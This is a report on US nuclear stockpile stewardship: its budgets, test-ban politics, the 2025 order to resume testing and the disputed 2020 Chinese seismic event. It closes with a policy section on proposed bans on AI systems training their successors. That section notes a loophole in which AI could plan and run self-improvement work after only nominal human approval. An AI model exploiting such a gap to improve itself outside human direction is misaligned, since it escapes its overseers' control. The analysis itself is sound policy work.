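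That month the opponents gained support from Brent Scowcroft, Henry Kissinger and John Deutch. Scowcroft had been national security adviser to two Republican presidents, and Kissinger had been secretary of state. Deutch had served Clinton as deputy secretary of defence and director of central intelligence. They supported the stewardship programme but thought it was too early to judge whether it could replace testing, and they urged the Senate to postpone the vote.

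On 13 October 1999, 48 senators voted for the treaty, 51 voted against it and one voted "present", leaving it 19 votes short of the 67 it needed. Schlesinger had predicted in 1993 that no treaty without an allowance for small tests would ever get 67 votes. Stewardship alone does not explain the defeat, because most Republicans voted against the treaty and almost all Democrats voted for it, and many opponents also doubted that anyone could detect small secret tests. The laboratories, whose opposition had helped to stop a treaty under Carter, gave this one qualified support, but that was not enough by itself to get it ratified.

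The defeat also ended an attempt to make the bargain more durable. An amendment to the resolution of ratification would have bound future presidents to Clinton's six Safeguards by making them conditions of the Senate's consent.

Senators had discussed other ways to connect the treaty with the programme. In 1997 Cochran suggested delaying the ban's start until the United States knew whether stewardship worked. Schlesinger proposed that American support for the treaty should lapse if Congress stopped funding the programme. Senator Pete Domenici, whose subcommittee funded the laboratories and whose state had two of them, doubted that anyone could guarantee the money without making it an entitlement, which the government would have to pay automatically every year. William Happer, a Princeton physicist and former Energy Department official, warned in AIP's article that if stewardship came to look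 like an indulgence, Congress would fund it at the level of public radio.

Congress kept funding the programme even though the Senate rejected the treaty. The 1993 law that established stewardship did not depend on ratification, so the laboratories kept their new mission and facilities after the vote. The treaty could not enter into force because it required ratification by the United States, among other countries. The 1992 law also no longer did much to prevent American tests. It had banned them after September 1996 only until another country tested, and India and Pakistan both tested in 1998. The moratorium now depended on each president's policy, the laboratories' funding depended on annual votes in Congress, and no law made either one a condition of the other.

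## What stewardship has cost and what it has delivered (2000–2026)

After the Senate rejected the treaty, stewardship depended on annual votes in Congress. Reis had told senators in 1997 that future funding was his main reservation, but Congress proved generous. Adjusted for inflation, the weapons budget is now more than twice what the Clinton administration requested for fiscal 2000. Most of it pays for factories, new and refurbished warheads, buildings and guards. The research that replaced nuclear tests receives about a sixth, so the total is a poor measure of what the end of testing has cost.

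### The budget since 1995

The Weapons Activities account pays for US warhead research, maintenance and production. The table's figures for 1995 and 2000 come from the article by Mello and colleagues in Issues in Science and Technology. The figures for 2022 to 2025 come from the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Nuclear Weapons Activities* (2025), and the rest come from the same agency's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026).

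| Fiscal year | Billions of dollars at the time | Billions of 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 (post-Cold War low) | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| 2000 (request) | 4.53 | 8.5 |
| 2022 | 15.92 | 17.5 |
| 2023 | 17.12 | 18.1 |
| 2024 | 19.11 | 19.6 |
| 2025 | 19.29 | 19.3 |
| 2026, regular appropriation | 20.38 | 19.8 |
| 2026, with one-off money | 24.26 | 23.6 |
| 2027 (request) | 27.44 | 25.9 |

The last column adjusts for inflation using the US consumer price index, which averaged 152.4 in 1995, 172.2 in 2000 and about 322 in 2025. The 1995 figure, for example, is 3.2 × 322 ÷ 152.4, or 6.8. The 2026 and 2027 figures use an assumed inflation rate of 3 per cent a year. Comparisons across decades are approximate because consumer prices are an imperfect guide to the cost of plutonium work and the account's internal categories have changed.

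The 2027 request is more than eight times the 1995 budget, or nearly four times when adjusted for inflation. Real spending roughly doubled between the 2000 request and 2022, and the regular appropriation then grew another 13 per cent by 2026.

The one-off money came from the 2025 budget reconciliation law, which gave the account an extra $3.885 billion to spend through fiscal 2029. NNSA intends to commit most of it in fiscal 2026, so published totals for that year differ. *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* (Liang, 2026) puts the year's funding at $24.2 billion, while the administration compares its 2027 request with the regular $20.38 billion. The request is a 13 per cent increase over the first figure and a 35 per cent increase over the second.

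Congress has not yet settled the 2027 figure. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved $22.07 billion, 8 per cent more than the regular 2026 amount but $5.37 billion less than the request. It noted that NNSA still had $2.61 billion uncommitted. The two armed services committees backed about $27 billion and $27.6 billion, but their bills authorise spending without providing the money.

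Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills when fiscal 2027 began on 1 October. A stopgap law was funding military construction until 11 December, largely at 2026 levels, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request*. On 12 November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its energy and water bill, which covers the weapons programme. The bill would give NNSA as a whole more than the $27.07 billion in the House bill, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*.

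Annual appropriations are normally late. The House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026) reports that President Trump signed the 2026 appropriation on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year. In 1997, Senator Domenici doubted that anyone could guarantee the laboratories' money without making it automatic. Nobody has made it automatic, but the laboratories have prospered.

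### The part that replaces testing

The budget line that comes closest to funding a substitute for testing is "stockpile research, technology and engineering". It pays for simulation codes and supercomputers, subcritical experiments, fusion lasers and the study of ageing plutonium. The administration requested $4.57 billion for it in 2027, out of $27.44 billion.

| Part of the 2027 request | Billions of dollars | Share |
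|---|---|---|
| Production modernisation | 8.79 | 32% |
| Stockpile management | 6.46 | 24% |
| Infrastructure and operations | 4.76 | 17% |
| Research, technology and engineering | 4.57 | 17% |
| Security, transport, computing and pensions | 2.87 | 10% |

The research line has grown more slowly than the rest of the account. Congress gave it $2.84 billion in 2022 and $3.31 billion in 2026, almost no increase after inflation. It also can't have contributed much to the long-term growth. The whole account grew by about $11.3 billion in 2025 dollars between the 2000 request and the regular 2026 appropriation. Even if the research line had started from nothing in 2000, it would have contributed only $3.2 billion of that.

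The budget line overstates the cost of replacing tests in one respect, because it includes a new "rapid and advanced capabilities" programme. Liang reports that NNSA formed this programme from parts of two older ones to design and prototype new weapons faster. The administration wants $499 million for it in 2027. Without that money, the request would be $4.07 billion.

In other respects the line understates the cost. The research needs buildings, guards and computer networks, which other lines pay for. Adding a share of these common costs in proportion to the size of the research budget raises the total by about $1.76 billion, to $6.33 billion. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* also places some equipment for subcritical experiments in the production budget. A fair range for the 2027 request is therefore about $4.1 billion to $6.3 billion, or 15 to 23 per cent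 of the account. Even this range counts all the remaining research as a consequence of the ban, although the laboratories ran simulations and non-nuclear experiments throughout the testing era.

Most of the remaining money goes to production. NNSA is running seven warhead modernisation programmes at once and also has to reach a capacity of 80 new plutonium pits a year as close to 2030 as possible. Liang reports that the plutonium work alone would cost $4.9 billion in 2027. The W93, a new submarine warhead, would take $1.1 billion, and the W87-1, for a new land-based missile, $913 million. *DOE's FY27 Budget Request*, from the Federation of American Scientists, attributes the surging costs to modernising the warheads for land-based missiles, submarines and bombers at the same time.

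The United States would need most of this with or without a ban, because warheads age even if nobody tests them, and the country replaced them more often in the testing era. But some of the cost may come from the ban, since a laboratory that cannot test has a strong reason to stay close to the original materials, even when nobody makes them any more. The Energy Department is now re-establishing a supply of high-purity depleted uranium and restarting equipment for a uranium-niobium alloy, both for weapon parts. If designers could test, they might have accepted a cheaper substitute and checked it in Nevada. The budget does not list the cost of this caution separately, and it may be considerable.

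### Two accounts of the baseline

People who agree on these figures can still disagree about whether stewardship was expensive, because they compare it with different things. Reis and colleagues wrote that the planned $4–5 billion a year was about what the nuclear testing programme had required. Mello and colleagues called the promised $4.5 billion a substantial increase over average Cold War funding for comparable work.

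Reis's comparison makes sense only if "the nuclear testing program" means the whole weapons enterprise in the years when testing was at its centre, not the test explosions alone. George Miller (2025), in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing*, gives the nuclear testing budget for 1985 as $548 million. That is about $740 million in the prices of 1993, when Reis's team made its estimate, and the planned cost of stewardship was roughly six times as much.

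The critics also counted the whole enterprise, but they averaged its cost over the Cold War and got about $4 billion a year in 1999 dollars. The fiscal 2000 request comes to $4.38 billion in the same dollars, about a tenth more. The actual difference was larger, because the Cold War average included the cost of managing nuclear waste and the 2000 request did not.

Both claims can be true. The critics say the laboratories' budgets had been falling for eight years before the bargain reversed the trend, so spending in the last decade of testing was probably above the Cold War average. A programme that matched that spending would also exceed the average. Reis's comparison shows that the country did not save money by giving up tests. Many people also expected the laboratories to come out of the Cold War with less money, and the critics' comparison shows that they did not. The payoff charge looks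 strongest when measured from the low point of 1995, because the 2000 request was 42 per cent higher in cash and 25 per cent higher after inflation.

In the critics' alternative budgets, the cost of stewardship depends little on the number of weapons. Cutting the arsenal from several thousand warheads to between 350 and 1,000 would have raised their proposed saving at the Energy Department only from $2.6 billion a year to $2.8 billion, and abolishing it by 2015 would have raised the saving only to $3 billion. The differences are small because understanding a warhead design costs much the same whether the country keeps 50 copies or 500.

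### Facilities that cost more than planned

Reis and colleagues concede that stewardship suffered cost overruns and delays. One example may be the operating cost of the National Ignition Facility, a large laser. In 1999, according to Mello and colleagues, it was expected to cost $1.2 billion to build, $128 million a year to operate, and $5 billion in total over its life. Miller puts its annual operating budget in 2025 at about $400 million. The planned $128 million is equivalent to $247 million in 2025 dollars, so the laser costs about 60 per cent more to run than planned, if both figures cover the same work.

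Over 30 years, that difference would come to about $4.6 billion in 2025 dollars, or twice the original construction estimate after adjusting for inflation. A government that pays for a facility to win a laboratory's support also takes on its running costs, which are hard to cut later without renegotiating the bargain. Congress shows little sign of wanting to cut them. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed more money than the administration had requested for an upgrade to increase the laser's fusion yield, and less than requested for the programme that includes subcritical experiments.

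The largest overrun in the 2027 budget documents is for the Uranium Processing Facility in Tennessee, which is unrelated to replacing nuclear tests. NNSA is building it to take over work from an old factory that does not meet modern safety standards. In December 2024 the Energy Department raised the project's cost to $10.35 billion and moved its completion date to January 2032. That sum would fund the entire research line for three years at the 2026 level. The department blames contractors, supply problems, labour shortages, inflation and its own "overly optimistic assumptions and planning estimates".

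Delays to the new subcritical equipment in Nevada do not necessarily show that replacing tests is unusually hard, because NNSA has also struggled to build a factory for processes it has carried out for decades. Members of Congress are looking into both kinds of project. In 2026 the House Armed Services Committee asked NNSA for a briefing on its efforts to control cost growth. The Senate Armed Services Committee directed the head of GAO to review how NNSA maintains its science and engineering facilities.

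### Assessments and renewed warheads

No annual assessment has recommended a nuclear test. According to Reis and colleagues, every assessment up to 2016 ended with a letter from the secretaries of defence and energy certifying the stockpile's safety and performance. In November 2025 Miller reported that the assessments still found no technical need for nuclear tests, including tiny hydronuclear ones. Congress requires the annual report, and NNSA keeps the ability to test in case a future assessment finds that a test is needed, according to FAS's *Introducing Certification of Technical Necessity for Resumption of Nuclear Explosive Testing*.

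Miller describes a demanding process in which the team responsible for a warhead presents its evaluation to the laboratory's director. Specialists from the other design laboratory examine the same weapon independently, and an internal "red team" looks for mistakes. The commander of Strategic Command, which would use the weapons, gets advice from a separate panel of experts and reports his own view. All of them rely on the only set of data available.

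An unbroken record of good assessments does not prove that the weapons are sound, because the assessors could share a blind spot and nobody has exploded one of the aged warheads to find out. Robert Barker warned the Senate in 1997 that assurances were plentiful the day before each bad surprise, and his warning still applies. But three decades of assessments are better evidence than the promises senators had in 1999, because the laboratories have since had to examine real faults and ageing. An advisory panel on the governance of the weapons programme told Congress in 2014 that stewardship "has succeeded in sustaining confidence in the U.S. nuclear deterrent", though the panel could not measure the weapons' reliability.

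Miller's change of mind is also evidence. In March 1992 he still held the view in his 1987 report, and told a House committee that the country was "not ready today for significantly reduced nuclear test limits". In 2025 he wrote that high confidence in the warheads does not currently require tests. He helped design the programme and directed Livermore from 2006, so he is defending his own work. Still, he has seen the classified evidence, and his new conclusion contradicts a position he defended in public for years.

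The renewed warheads are a more tangible result. A life-extension programme replaces or refurbishes a warhead's ageing parts and returns the warhead to service, typically for another 20 to 30 years. By 2016 the laboratories and factories had finished refurbishing the W87 missile warhead and completed more than half of the W76-1 submarine warheads. They were also developing the B61-12 bomb to replace four older versions. In fiscal 2026 the B61-12 and the altered W88 submarine warhead moved from the modernisation budget to routine maintenance. NNSA expects to produce the first renewed W80-4 cruise-missile warhead in fiscal 2027.

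These programmes kept nuclear designs that the United States had already tested. Miller calls the results "no more 'new' than a refurbished 1980's Chevrolet". He says the laboratories are just starting to consider designs that differ in some details from anything tested but stay within the range of past tests. The success of the earlier programmes is weaker evidence for these newer designs.

Congress has also changed its mind about how far the laboratories should go in developing new weapons. In 2005 it told NNSA to study whether the tools of stewardship could produce a new, highly reliable warhead. Los Alamos and Livermore competed to design one, but Congress refused to let either concept proceed. Twenty years later it instructed NNSA to set up the rapid capabilities programme. The 2027 request includes a further $100 million for future weapons, one of which is probably a bomb for destroying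 underground bunkers. The research channel preserved the ability to design weapons, as the 1993 law intended, and elected officials decided whether to use it.

### Whether occasional tests would be cheaper

Mark Schneider, an analyst who wants the United States to resume testing, argued in a September 2025 paper that stewardship is "inherently costly and less effective than even minimal nuclear testing". He claimed that one year's operating budget for the National Ignition Facility would pay for enough tests to assure the stockpile's safety and effectiveness, and even to develop new weapons. Miller quotes the paper and responds to it.

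Miller replied with the 1985 testing budget, which he converts to $1.65 billion in today's dollars, about four times the laser's annual budget. He expects the true cost to be much higher, because a test today would have to comply with many rules that did not exist in 1985. He points out that NNSA's whole research line was about $3.3 billion. A test programme on the 1985 scale would use up half of that.

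This comparison is not quite fair to Schneider, who proposed far fewer tests. The 1985 budget supported a full programme, most of it for new designs and weapon effects. A few tests would cost less in total but more per test, because the country would have to keep a site, instruments and trained crews ready for very little use. Neither man estimates the cost of a small modern programme. Schneider could be right that a handful of explosions would cost less than a year of stewardship.

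Those explosions could replace stewardship only if there were enough of them to show that the warheads were reliable. Suppose a type of warhead works nine times out of ten. The chance that 29 of them in a row would work is 0.9 to the power of 29, or slightly under 5 per cent. The United States would therefore need 29 straight successes to be 95 per cent confident, from the tests alone, that a type was at least 90 per cent reliable. For the seven basic types in the stockpile it would need 203 tests, about a fifth of all those it carried out between 1945 and 1992, and the laboratories never tested at anything like that rate.

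A single test is much more informative about a flaw that all the weapons of a type share. If designers have misunderstood how an aged part behaves, the first test might reveal the mistake, as happened with the cruise-missile warhead in the 1980s. This is the best argument for occasional tests, and Miller does not fully answer it. He says that stockpile tests usually required compromises that made the device differ from the weapon in service, and covered only one set of conditions. They also rarely showed why a weapon behaved as it did. The JASON panel's 1995 objection is stronger, since a successful test today would be less and less informative about the warheads as they aged towards 2040.

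Occasional tests would therefore supplement stewardship. The laboratories would still have to inspect the weapons, calculate which fault most needed a test and interpret the result. The two directors who wrote to Senator Kyl in 1997 had reached the same conclusion, although both saw some value in testing.

The same figures suggest that replacing tests costs roughly $1.4 billion a year. The 2026 research line, without the parts that became the rapid capabilities programme, was about $3 billion, and a test programme of the 1985 size would have cost $1.65 billion. The true figure would be lower, because the laboratories also did a good deal of other research in the testing era. But it would be higher if the country would otherwise have kept only a small test programme after the Cold War, because stopping would then have saved less. Shared overheads would raise it further. On any of these assumptions,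 the net cost is a small part of a $20 billion account.

Schneider also blames the lack of testing for slow and expensive life-extension programmes. Miller thinks the main bottleneck is in the factories, and gives an example from 1974, when a new design for part of a bomb failed to perform as expected. He took over the team, and within about four months they had designed, built and successfully tested a replacement. He credits the speed to clear authority, sensible risk-taking and a capable production system. The example supports his view about the factories, but it also supports Schneider's view about testing, because Miller's team could check its design with an explosion. A team working today would have to rely on simulations and partial experiments, which is likely to take longer.

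### Costs outside the budget

Stewardship also requires the country to trust the laboratories. Outsiders could understand the result of a nuclear test even without seeing the details. An annual assessment rests on classified data, on codes that few people can run, and on the judgement of experts whose employers receive the programme's money. Miller acknowledges that assessments "are not a proof" and that most of the programme's successes remain secret. He also argues that assessments relied on judgement in the testing era too, and that judgement always mattered more than the number of explosions. He is largely right, but a test could show that an expert was wrong in a way that no simulation can.

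Critics with opposite aims have complained about this. Mello and his co-authors, who favoured disarmament, warned in 1999 that stewardship would replace objective measures of reliability with a "subjective level of confidence" belonging to the laboratories alone, which they feared would give the laboratories an unprecedented hold over nuclear policy. Schneider, who wants more weapons development, wrote in 2025 that certification had become "a quasi-political exercise" and that vested interests had developed at the laboratories. Mello's group expected the laboratories to exaggerate problems to get new work, while Schneider thinks they play problems down to protect stewardship. In their assessments, the laboratory directors have never said that they needed a test, which fits Mello's suspicion poorly but does not rule out Schneider's.

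Miller considers overconfidence the main risk at the laboratories, and asks whether the people making the judgements know the limits of their knowledge. He doubts that a few demonstration tests would help, because they would probably succeed and could make designers overconfident. A large programme of difficult new designs, with some failures, would teach humility, but he thinks it unnecessary and too expensive. He also reports that the skills needed for major changes to a warhead have weakened from lack of use. Congress set out to preserve those skills in 1993, and the programme has fallen short of that goal.

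As a cheaper remedy, Miller recommends that Congress order an extensive external review of the basis for confidence in the stockpile, with access to all the classified data. He says the last such review was in November 1999, a month after the Senate vote. Its members included Harold Agnew and James Schlesinger, who had both argued against a complete test ban. Almost every weapon designer with test experience has retired since then, so a new panel would have few people who could compare the laboratories' predictions with explosions they had seen.

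## The 2025 order to resume testing and what it shows about the bargain

President Donald Trump ordered new nuclear tests even though the laboratories were confident in the warheads. On 29 October 2025 he wrote on social media that, because other countries had testing programmes, he had told the Department of War (his administration's name for the Defense Department) to start testing American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". He wrote that the process would begin immediately (Losey, *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US*, 2025). Three weeks earlier David Beck, his nominee to run NNSA's warhead programmes, had told a Senate hearing that there was no technical need for a test (ExchangeMonitor, *Rosen grills NNSA defense programs nominee on nuclear weapons testing*, 2025).

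### What the order meant

The message was hard to interpret. AFSA, the American diplomats' association, pointed out that the Defense Department tests missiles and bombers, but NNSA would carry out any nuclear test. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026) say in *Nuclear Testing* that it was unclear at first whether Trump meant only more missile tests. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said on 31 October that testing was a responsible way to make sure the weapons worked. Two days later Energy Secretary Chris Wright spoke of "system tests" on the other parts of a weapon, with no nuclear explosion, which would mean the president had ordered work that the laboratories were already doing.

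State Department officials interpreted the order differently in February 2026. On 6 February, just as the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces expired, Under Secretary Thomas DiNanno addressed the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. He said China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and had prepared for others with yields in the hundreds of tons, according to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* (2026). He also repeated earlier American findings that Russia had conducted supercritical, or hydronuclear, experiments. The Washington Times (2026) reported that he said Trump was prepared to resume testing because of these violations.

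Assistant Secretary Christopher Yeaw went further in a talk on 17 February, described in *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026). He said "equal basis" meant matching a standard that China and Russia had already set, not returning to the giant atmospheric explosions of the 1950s. He was therefore talking about small nuclear explosions, which the American zero-yield rule forbids. He gave no date and left the decision to Trump.

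Five weeks later, on 24 March, DiNanno told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that officials had still not settled "how or what any testing program would look like", Reuters (2026) reported. He said nobody had discussed atmospheric tests, but he did not rule out underground ones.

NNSA was, however, planning to carry out the president's directive on testing before the end of 2028, according to an internal planning document from February cited in Kimball (2026), *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right*. That could be three years after an order meant to take effect immediately. The wording Kimball quotes could mean nuclear explosions or only more non-nuclear tests.

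The budget request for fiscal 2027, published in April, has no line for nuclear tests, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA budget increase driven by weapons activities, no nuclear testing line item* (2026). It includes more money for the dummy warheads that the armed forces fly on missiles and aircraft. This is only weak evidence that the administration had dropped the idea of an explosive test, because the deadline is the end of 2028 and NNSA could ask for the money the following year.

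On 13 May Wright told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the laboratory directors and the commander of Strategic Command had again certified the weapons based on non-explosive work. He added that there "may be other reasons" for a president to want a nuclear test. Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, supported him on the technical point but said the question was also geopolitical and political. These details come from TASS, the Russian state news agency, which has an obvious interest in the subject. *Wright: ‘not a need for explosive testing’* (Salem, 2026), an American trade report, matches the TASS account on the main points.

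On 30 September 2026, NNSA set off a chemical explosion in Nevada. Crews prepared a very large cavity about 1,000 feet underground and detonated explosives in it to imitate a muffled nuclear test, according to remarks by NNSA's Matthew Napoli in the newspaper Türkiye Gazetesi. NNSA said that crews added radioactive tracers and that researchers recorded ground motion, low-frequency sound and electromagnetic signals and took chemical samples. The newspaper noted that Washington had not yet said clearly whether it would resume explosive nuclear tests. *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026) reports that on 15 November Mikhail Ulyanov, a Russian envoy in Vienna, said it would be "too optimistic" to rule out a return to testing.

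### The event of 22 June 2020

Much of the public case against China relies on one faint seismic signal. Yeaw said that the Makanchi seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 09:18 GMT that day. He thought it was almost certainly a single explosion, muffled by a large underground cavity, and dismissed earthquakes and mining blasts as explanations. According to Kimball, American officials put the yield at 10 tons of TNT.

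Makanchi belongs to the monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), the body in Vienna that is preparing to enforce the treaty. *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026), issued on 6 February, says that the network can detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tons or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima yield. That threshold is 50 times the yield that American officials claim. The statement also says that the network detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test on the day of the alleged explosion.

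In a second statement on 17 February, Floyd (2026) reported that the network had picked up two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. He said these data alone could not establish the cause with confidence.

The reported locations fit poorly with the American account. Yeaw placed the explosion at the Lop Nur test site, but Floyd's coordinates for the two events are well over 100 kilometres away, according to *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), an analysis from the Japanese research institute JIIA. The coordinates are also nearly 60 kilometres apart. Law in Action's *Can it Be An Earthquake?* explains that two jolts in quick succession can come from an explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity, or from earthquakes. An explosion and a collapse would happen in the same place, so the coordinates, if accurate, count against that explanation. But estimated locations for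 events this weak can be far off.

Other analysts have not settled the matter. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so it tends to produce stronger compression waves, relative to shear waves, than an earthquake does. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian seismic institute, found that the ratio in this signal looked like an explosion's. He cautioned that only one station had recorded the weak signal and that a natural event remained possible, according to a blog post, *U.S. Discloses Fresh Seismic Evidence Alleging China's Secret 2020 Nuclear Test* (2026). The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, saw no unusual activity at Lop Nur in satellite images from around that date. However, a small test in an existing tunnel might not leave anything for a satellite to see.

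The public evidence is therefore compatible with a secret test but falls well short of proving one. The United States may have intelligence that it has not released. On 23 February Yeaw told the Conference on Disarmament that he believed "more will be coming".

China denied the charge. Its ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited Floyd's first statement in China's defence, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). That statement only weakly supports the denial, because the network could easily have missed a 10-ton explosion. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira add that China did not comment on the two seismic events. Russia also denies the accusations against it. Its foreign ministry called them groundless on 24 September 2026 and said the country was still observing the moratorium it has kept since 1990, Interfax reported.

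International inspectors can visit the site of a suspicious event only once the treaty is in force. Nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its own in 2023. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries were practising such an inspection in Namibia, Floyd told Chernenko in an interview for the newspaper Kommersant. Yeaw argues that the treaty is "basically a fig leaf" if the organisation cannot notice low-yield tests. He is right about the seismic network's weakness, but the treaty's remedy for it is inspection, which American ratification would bring closer.

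### What the assessments could not settle

Under Clinton's Safeguard F, a return to testing would start with a report that officials could no longer certify a critical weapon. Nobody made such a report in 2025. The annual assessments directly address Hegseth's argument that the country should make sure its weapons work. DiNanno and Yeaw argued instead that rivals were gaining from tests that the United States denied itself. What the laboratories learn about American warheads cannot show whether China is cheating.

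Officials had considered testing for political reasons before. Trump's first administration promised in 2018 to keep the moratorium (Congressional Research Service, 2025), but in 2020 some of its members debated a test as a way to gain leverage over Russia and China in arms control talks, according to Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026). That argument for testing does not depend on anything being wrong with the weapons, so better simulation cannot weaken it.

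Reis thought that the annual assessment put the laboratories in a powerful position. Since October 2025 that power has looked one-sided, because a director who asked for a test could badly damage the moratorium, but a director who says no test is needed cannot stop a president from ordering one. Williams's public remarks fit this pattern. The Arms Control Association's *No Need to Test, Says NNSA Nominee* reports that at his confirmation hearing in April 2025 he said he would not advise testing and that the decision was above his pay grade. By January 2026 he was saying that it was "certainly not my job to agree" with the president on the question, according to Salem (2026), *NNSA’s Williams: President Trump will make call on nuclear testing*.

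If the alleged Chinese test yielded 10 tons, it was far below the sizes that the JASON panel considered informative in 1995, so an American test of the same size would reveal very little about American warheads. China might learn more from such tests, because it has carried out far fewer and is expanding its arsenal. Specialists who spoke to Losey expected other countries to test if the United States did, and to use the chance to catch up.

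Yeaw's complaint of an "intolerable disadvantage" would be stronger if China began testing at several hundred tons, the yield at which explosions start to be useful to designers. Even then, American tests would not undo what China had learned. Their purpose would be to punish, bargain or avoid looking weak. A president may think those reasons sufficient, but they are outside the laboratories' expertise.

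Better access to test sites would deal with the suspicion more directly. In a speech published as the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Kimball urged the nuclear powers to agree, before the treaty takes effect, on technical measures to rule out secret low-yield tests. In 2023, Jill Hruby offered one such measure, mutual visits to subcritical experiments. The weapons laboratories' skills would be useful here too. Williams said of the September experiment that "it takes nuclear expertise to detect nuclear activities".

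### Restraint and readiness

On the more favourable of two plausible views, stewardship has helped the moratorium by removing the laboratories' motive to ask for tests. They were still asking for them in 1993. After Trump's order, the Energy Department and NNSA said that explosive tests were unnecessary, both publicly and in private advice to the White House, according to the Arms Control Association.

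The laboratories now want things in Nevada other than nuclear tests, including two advanced X-ray machines. Jacky Rosen, a senator from the state, has toured the underground laboratory where crews are making room for them. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, her office says that, according to experts, the machines will give far better data than a nuclear test could. Rosen has also obtained commitments from every nominee to lead NNSA or Strategic Command that they would not recommend testing. She has local reasons to oppose explosions, but the commitments are on the record, and a president who wants a test would have to overrule the people responsible for the weapons.

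On the less favourable view, the same programme keeps the site, staff and skills that make a return to testing possible. Any underground explosion would almost certainly take place at the Nevada site. Defense Daily's *Energy Secretary Stresses Importance Of NNSS And Non-Explosive Tests* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Representative Susie Lee pressed Wright about unstable funding for three projects there, including a new access shaft and construction for the ZEUS neutron source. These projects serve subcritical experiments, but they also maintain the mining and underground measurement experience that a nuclear test would require. A presidential directive still requires the country to stay technically ready for a full test. The tower for Icecap, a joint test with Britain that was nearly ready when the moratorium began, stands beyond the crater left by the last American test.

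Clinton openly promised this readiness in Safeguard C, so it was part of the bargain as well as a side effect of the research. Its practical value is limited. CSIS's *Can the United States Immediately Return to Nuclear Testing?* judged an early return unlikely for both technical and political reasons. Closing the site and letting the staff disperse would further delay any president who wanted to test. It would also end the subcritical experiments there, leaving less evidence about plutonium, and the directors might eventually have to ask for a test themselves.

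Stewardship has probably done more to restrain testing than to encourage it. More than a year after the order, the United States had a site and a willing president but had not tested. Stewardship is not the only reason, because testing is also unpopular. Three-quarters of Americans supported the global moratorium in a 2024 University of Maryland survey, and Nevada's legislature voted unanimously in May 2025 to support the American moratorium. Members of Congress introduced bills to block tests within days of Trump's announcement.

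The threat of foreign retaliation is another deterrent. On 5 November 2025 Vladimir Putin said that Russia would respond if the United States or another party to the treaty tested. According to Kommersant, his government has told the defence ministry and the state nuclear company to prepare the Arctic test site at Novaya Zemlya just in case. Floyd has warned of a "domino effect" in which one major power's test leads others to test. Russia's preparations make a rapid series of tests more likely, whatever the American laboratories say about the need to test.

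## Proposed bans on AI-driven successor training and the research they would still allow

The test ban depends on the rule that a permitted experiment never starts a self-sustaining chain reaction. Physicists can apply this rule, even if outsiders cannot always check compliance. Nobody has agreed on a comparable rule for AI systems that do the research and training behind their own successors. The proposals of 2025 and 2026 range from a ban on AI systems improving themselves with nobody in charge to a ban on all large training runs, and they differ just as much in the research they would still allow.

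### Three versions of a ban

To build a new model, researchers at AI companies think of changes to the method and try them in small experiments, while engineers write code and prepare data. A training run then adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well, and post-training shapes how it behaves. AI systems can take over the research and the engineering. The training run is a computation whether people or AI systems do that work, and for the most advanced models it needs thousands of specialised chips.

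The narrowest ban would forbid only a process that AI runs from end to end. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes a "red line" that an international group of scientists has called for, under which no AI system could improve itself without explicit human approval. Companies could still train models of any size as long as people were in charge, and their staff could use AI to write code or analyse results. But the red line requires people only to approve the work, not to direct it, so a manager could satisfy it by approving a project that AI then planned and carried out alone.

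A wider ban would cover any part of the work that AI leads, such as deciding which experiments to run. People could still train very large models, though probably more slowly. Such a ban would be hard to define. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines the automation of AI research and development (R&D) as any use of AI that accelerates progress in it. A ban with that definition would cover a tool that autocompletes code. A narrower definition would need a test of whether a person or an AI led a piece of work, and the companies hold most of the evidence for that.

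The third version limits the size of training runs, whether a person or an AI directs them. It would also stop people from training large models, but an inspector could check compliance by counting chips and hours, without having to determine who had the ideas.

| What the ban forbids | What it leaves alone | What an inspector must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Research and training that AI runs from end to end | Human-led training of any size, with AI assistance | Whether people really direct the work |
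| Any part of the work that AI leads | Training of any size that people plan and lead | Who led each piece of work |
| Training above a size limit | Smaller runs, including automated ones, and the use of existing models | How much computing a run uses |

A size limit is easier to check, but it would still allow an AI system to train small successors or find better training methods for later use. Advocates of size limits therefore usually want limits on research as well.

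Some campaigners have called for a ban without choosing among these versions. According to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, over 50,000 people signed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at practically all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely. The statement would prohibit a result without specifying which experiments lead to it.

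### How much of the work AI did in 2026

In 2026, a ban on fully automated training would have stopped little or nothing, but one on AI-led research would have stopped a lot. The figures behind this comparison come mainly from the developers.

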